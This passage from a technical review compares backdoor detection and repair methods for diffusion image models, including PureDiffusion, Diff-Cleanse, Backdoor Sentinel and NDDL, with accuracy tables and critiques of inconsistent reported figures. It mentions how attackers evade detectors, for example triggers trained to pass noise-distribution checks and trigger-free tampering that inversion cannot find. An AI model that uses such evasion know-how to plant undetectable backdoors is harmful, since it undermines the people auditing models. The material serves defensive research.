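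The defender needs λₜ, and its formula differs between BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, so a defender who computes it has to guess which attack to look for. For defenders who cannot see the weights, Truong and Le suggest planting a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the model and measuring λₜ there. But this means fine-tuning the copy, which requires access to the weights.

Once it has a candidate trigger, PureDiffusion applies two tests. The first generates pictures with and without the trigger, and flags the model if the pictures without it differ from one another at least five times as much as those with it. The second flags the model if the candidate trigger differs too much from the near-zero triggers recovered from clean models. The table gives detection accuracy from Truong and Le's own evaluation on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. The "difficult" triggers include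 a large stop sign and warning signs.

| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Default | 75.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion | Difficult | 33.4% | 41.2% | 95.1% |
| TrojDiff | Default | 57.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | Difficult | 38.2% | 77.0% | 98.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | Default | 27.7% | 91.3% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Difficult | 28.3% | 32.6% | 82.7% |

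Two thirds of the models had backdoors, so calling every model clean would score 33%. Several of the older methods' results are around that level. With difficult triggers, TERD found 6% of the VillanDiffusion backdoors, while PureDiffusion found 76%.

PureDiffusion flags a model if either of its two tests does, which should catch attackers who evade only one. On its own, the first test missed nearly half of the backdoored models when the attacker used several target pictures, and the second missed about three quarters when the trigger resembled noise. Truong and Le report that the combination cleared about 99% of clean models in both situations. If the rule is as they describe it, that figure can't be right, because the weaker test alone cleared only 93% and adding a second test cannot reduce false alarms.

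### Looking for a lack of variety

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) searches for any pattern that makes a model's pictures unusually alike. It adds a candidate trigger to a batch of noise samples, generates pictures from them, measures the pictures' similarity with CLIP, and adjusts the trigger to make them more alike. Clean models also have patterns that do this, but the resulting pictures are usually flat colour or noise. A second term in the loss therefore penalises pictures with too little or too much random detail. Without that term, average detection accuracy fell from 97–100% to 51–75%, depending on the attack.

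In a test on 177 clean models and 196 with backdoors from BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion, Diff-Cleanse identified every model correctly in all groups except VillanDiffusion with fast samplers on CIFAR-10, where it identified 97%. However, the paper's appendix gives a looser similarity threshold for backdoors that produce images from a whole class, such as horses, than for those that produce one picture, and a real defender would not know in advance which to use.

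Elijah did better in Jiang and colleagues' tests than in Truong and Le's, with 100% on BadDiffusion. This may be because Jiang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on examples of clean and backdoored models to interpret Elijah's measurements.

Diff-Cleanse can also repair a model. It estimates how much each channel matters for clean noise and for noise with the guessed trigger, removes the 1% to 2% of channels whose importance differs most between the two, and fine-tunes what remains. The fine-tuning can use clean pictures generated by the model itself, so the defender needs no original data. After the repair, the real trigger almost never worked, and FID rose by about 3 to 4 points. Even a poor guess at the trigger was enough to find the right channels. This fits BackdoorDM's observation that some neurons respond much more strongly to triggered noise.

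A service that accepts starting noise from users can also screen it for triggers. Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024) did this in *DisDet* by checking whether the noise values follow a bell curve. The check caught every trigger then in use, but they also trained triggers that nearly always pass it. It is simpler for the service to generate the noise itself.

### Backdoor Sentinel and the noise log

The trigger inversion described so far looks for a pattern in the noise. In text-to-image models, the trigger is usually a word or phrase, and a defender may want to check each prompt as it arrives. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for an auditor who cannot see a company's model weights but can get a log of the noise predictions from each run.

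The detector compares the predictions at neighbouring steps:

Dₜ = mean squared difference between ε̂ₜ and ε̂ₜ₋₁

For ordinary prompts, this number follows a stable course. When a trigger pulls the picture towards the attacker's target, the number jumps at some steps. The auditor records the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ of Dₜ for 500 clean prompts, then flags any prompt for which Dₜ exceeds μₜ + kₜ · σₜ at any step in the window being checked.

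The multiplier kₜ runs from 2.5 where clean prompts vary a lot to 6 where they vary little. For example, if clean prompts average 0.010 at an early step with a standard deviation of 0.002, the limit is 0.010 + 2.5 × 0.002 = 0.015. The main test checks about 30 of 50 steps, and each check can raise a false alarm. With a multiplier of 3 throughout, about 4% of clean prompts would fail at least one check, even if the values followed a bell curve and the steps were independent.

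The table compares the detector's accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with that of NaviT2I, the best older method tested. NaviT2I looks at how individual words change neuron activity.

| Attack | NaviT2I | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, sentence as trigger | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| EvilEdit | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Personalised model (DreamBooth) | 52.7% | 74.9% |
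| Average | 75.1% | 86.1% |

Wang and colleagues' detector catches VillanDiffusion easily because the attack replaces the whole picture. It gets about a quarter of prompts wrong for EvilEdit, which swaps only one object. On SDXL, its average accuracy over four attacks fell to 78.5%. For Stable Diffusion 3, Wang and colleagues had to compare latents instead of noise predictions. They tested only BadT2I on that model, and the average was 81.1%.

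The log also has to come from runs with the same guidance strength as the clean baseline. If a user changes the guidance strength, all the predictions shift, and detection gets much worse unless the auditor keeps a separate baseline for each strength. Changing the sampler had little effect.

Backdoor Sentinel also includes a repair method. A language model writes 100 variations on one flagged prompt, keeping its original wording so that any trigger stays in. A reference model generates an image for each variation, and the defender fine-tunes the suspect model towards those images, only at the steps where the detector found the jump. This took about three minutes on an A100 graphics card and cut the average success rate of four attacks from 84.9% to 1.5%, with almost no change in FID on clean prompts. The reference model was an untampered Stable Diffusion 1.4, which a defender could use instead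 of repairing the suspect model. The repair is therefore worthwhile mainly when the suspect model has since learned something the original can't do.

### Other text-to-image detectors

Li, Liu and colleagues reported higher figures with a related idea in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026). Their detector, NDDL, needs full access to the model. They train a small network on clean prompts to predict how the attention maps, the latent and the noise prediction will change from one step to the next. A prompt looks suspicious if the actual changes differ from the predicted ones over any short stretch of steps. To find the trigger, they replace each word in turn with a bland one and check which replacement reduces the anomaly.

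On Stable Diffusion 1.5, NDDL's accuracy was between 96.8% and 99% against BadT2I, EvilEdit, RickRolling and two attacks from 2026, MasqLoRA and STEBA. STEDF, another 2026 detector, was slightly less accurate on most of them but reached only 89.3% on STEBA. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a different architecture, NDDL identified 91.2% of prompts correctly in a test with RickRolling.

These figures don't show that NDDL is better than Backdoor Sentinel. The older NaviT2I scored 94.8% on EvilEdit in this test and 63.4% in the other. The version of Stable Diffusion doesn't explain the gap, because Wang and colleagues also tried version 1.5 and got 66.1%. The prompts and trigger words also differed, and those differences may affect the scores more than the choice of detector does.

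The two papers also differ on which sampling steps best reveal a backdoor. For BadT2I, Backdoor Sentinel locates the disturbance in the first fifth of sampling, while Li and colleagues got their worst results from the early steps and their best from the middle. Using noise predictions alone, their detector scored only 58.7% on BadT2I, while Backdoor Sentinel scores above 90%. The detectors summarise the predictions differently, so both results could be correct, but someone should run them on the same models.

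### What an independent comparison found

BackdoorDM, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, tested four defences and found most of them limited. The exception was TERD, which made no mistakes when checking individual noise inputs for triggers from BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. Deciding whether an unknown model has a backdoor is harder, and TERD struggled with that task in Truong and Le's tests.

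Elijah's repair worked well on BadDiffusion, where the error against the target picture rose from 0.02 to 0.36 with almost no loss of image quality. On TrojDiff the error rose only from 0.07 to 0.11, and FID got 12 points worse.

For text-to-image models, the simplest defence is to swap synonyms into the prompt or change some of its letters in the hope of breaking the trigger, but this has given erratic results.

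| Attack | Success before | Success with disturbed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 96.8% | 100% |
| BadT2I, object swap | 40.3% | 83.3% |
| Textual inversion | 88.7% | 40.0% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 45.0% |

It is hard to see why misspelling a prompt should double the success of BadT2I, so there may be a fault in the test.

T2IShield searches the attention maps for triggers and edits the model to remove them. In the benchmark, it lowered the success rate of all five object-swapping attacks to zero, but it also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary prompts to zero. Either the repair destroyed the models or something went wrong in the measurement, so these results don't show that the defence works.

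BackdoorDM doesn't include Diff-Cleanse, PureDiffusion or the 2026 detectors, so the good results for those methods come from the people who developed them.

### When there is no trigger to find

None of these tests includes trigger-free tampering. Trigger inversion fails on a model like CRAFTed-Diffusion because there is no trigger to recover. Diff-Cleanse looks for outputs that are too similar, so it would probably miss the tampered tench model as well, which still generates varied images. Backdoor Sentinel and NDDL set their baseline by running clean prompts through the suspect model. If "Photo of a tench" is among those prompts, the tampered behaviour becomes part of the baseline. An auditor could take the baseline from a trusted copy instead, but nobody has tested whether such small changes to the weights would be detectable.

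The most dependable check is a file hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A user who downloads a re-uploaded copy of Stable Diffusion can detect any change to the weights by comparing the copy's hash with the one from the original publisher. This doesn't help with a fine-tuned model that exists only in the attacker's version, or with an attack like DiffusionHijack, which doesn't change the model file.

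If the hashes differ, the user can subtract the trusted weights from the suspect ones, but the size of the difference is little help in judging harm. CRAFTed-Diffusion changes a typical weight by less than two millionths. Storing the model at half precision, a common way to save memory, rounds a weight of 0.02 by about four millionths on average, and ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights much more.

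Comparing pictures is more informative. The user gives both models the same prompts and starting noise, then runs a classifier on the results. BackdoorDM comes closest to testing this. It measured how much pictures from backdoored models differed from the clean model's on ordinary prompts. The difference, measured by LPIPS, was between 0.17 and 0.22 for the object swaps by RickRolling, EvilEdit and BadT2I, so those backdoors were detectable even without a trigger. It was only 0.006 for textual inversion, which ties the backdoor to the meaning of one new word. But harmless fine-tuning also changes pictures, so a difference is only a reason to look closer.

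To detect tampering like CRAFTed-Diffusion's, the user would check whether the classifier is less accurate on pictures from the suspect model than on pictures from a clean one. Based on Beerens and Higham's figures, a handful of pictures would expose the tench model. For churches, where accuracy fell from 94% to 83%, a standard statistical test needs about 130 pictures from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. For parachutes, it needs about 1,000. The user also doesn't know which class the attacker chose. Checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes with 130 pictures from each model would take about six days at two seconds per picture, and about 50 classes would raise false alarms at the usual 5% threshold. These estimates assume that the user tests with the right classifier, because the pictures may not fool any other.

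A system could run each picture through several classifiers with different architectures and flag those on which they disagree, whichever family of attack produced them. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, DiffAttack fooled other classifiers only about 35% of the time, so a majority vote would often still be correct. *Latent Transfer Attack* fooled unseen classifiers on 98% of images with one surrogate, so the majority would usually be wrong. Classifiers also disagree about many non-adversarial pictures, such as Stable Diffusion's cassette players, so sending disputed images to a person makes more sense than rejecting them automatically.
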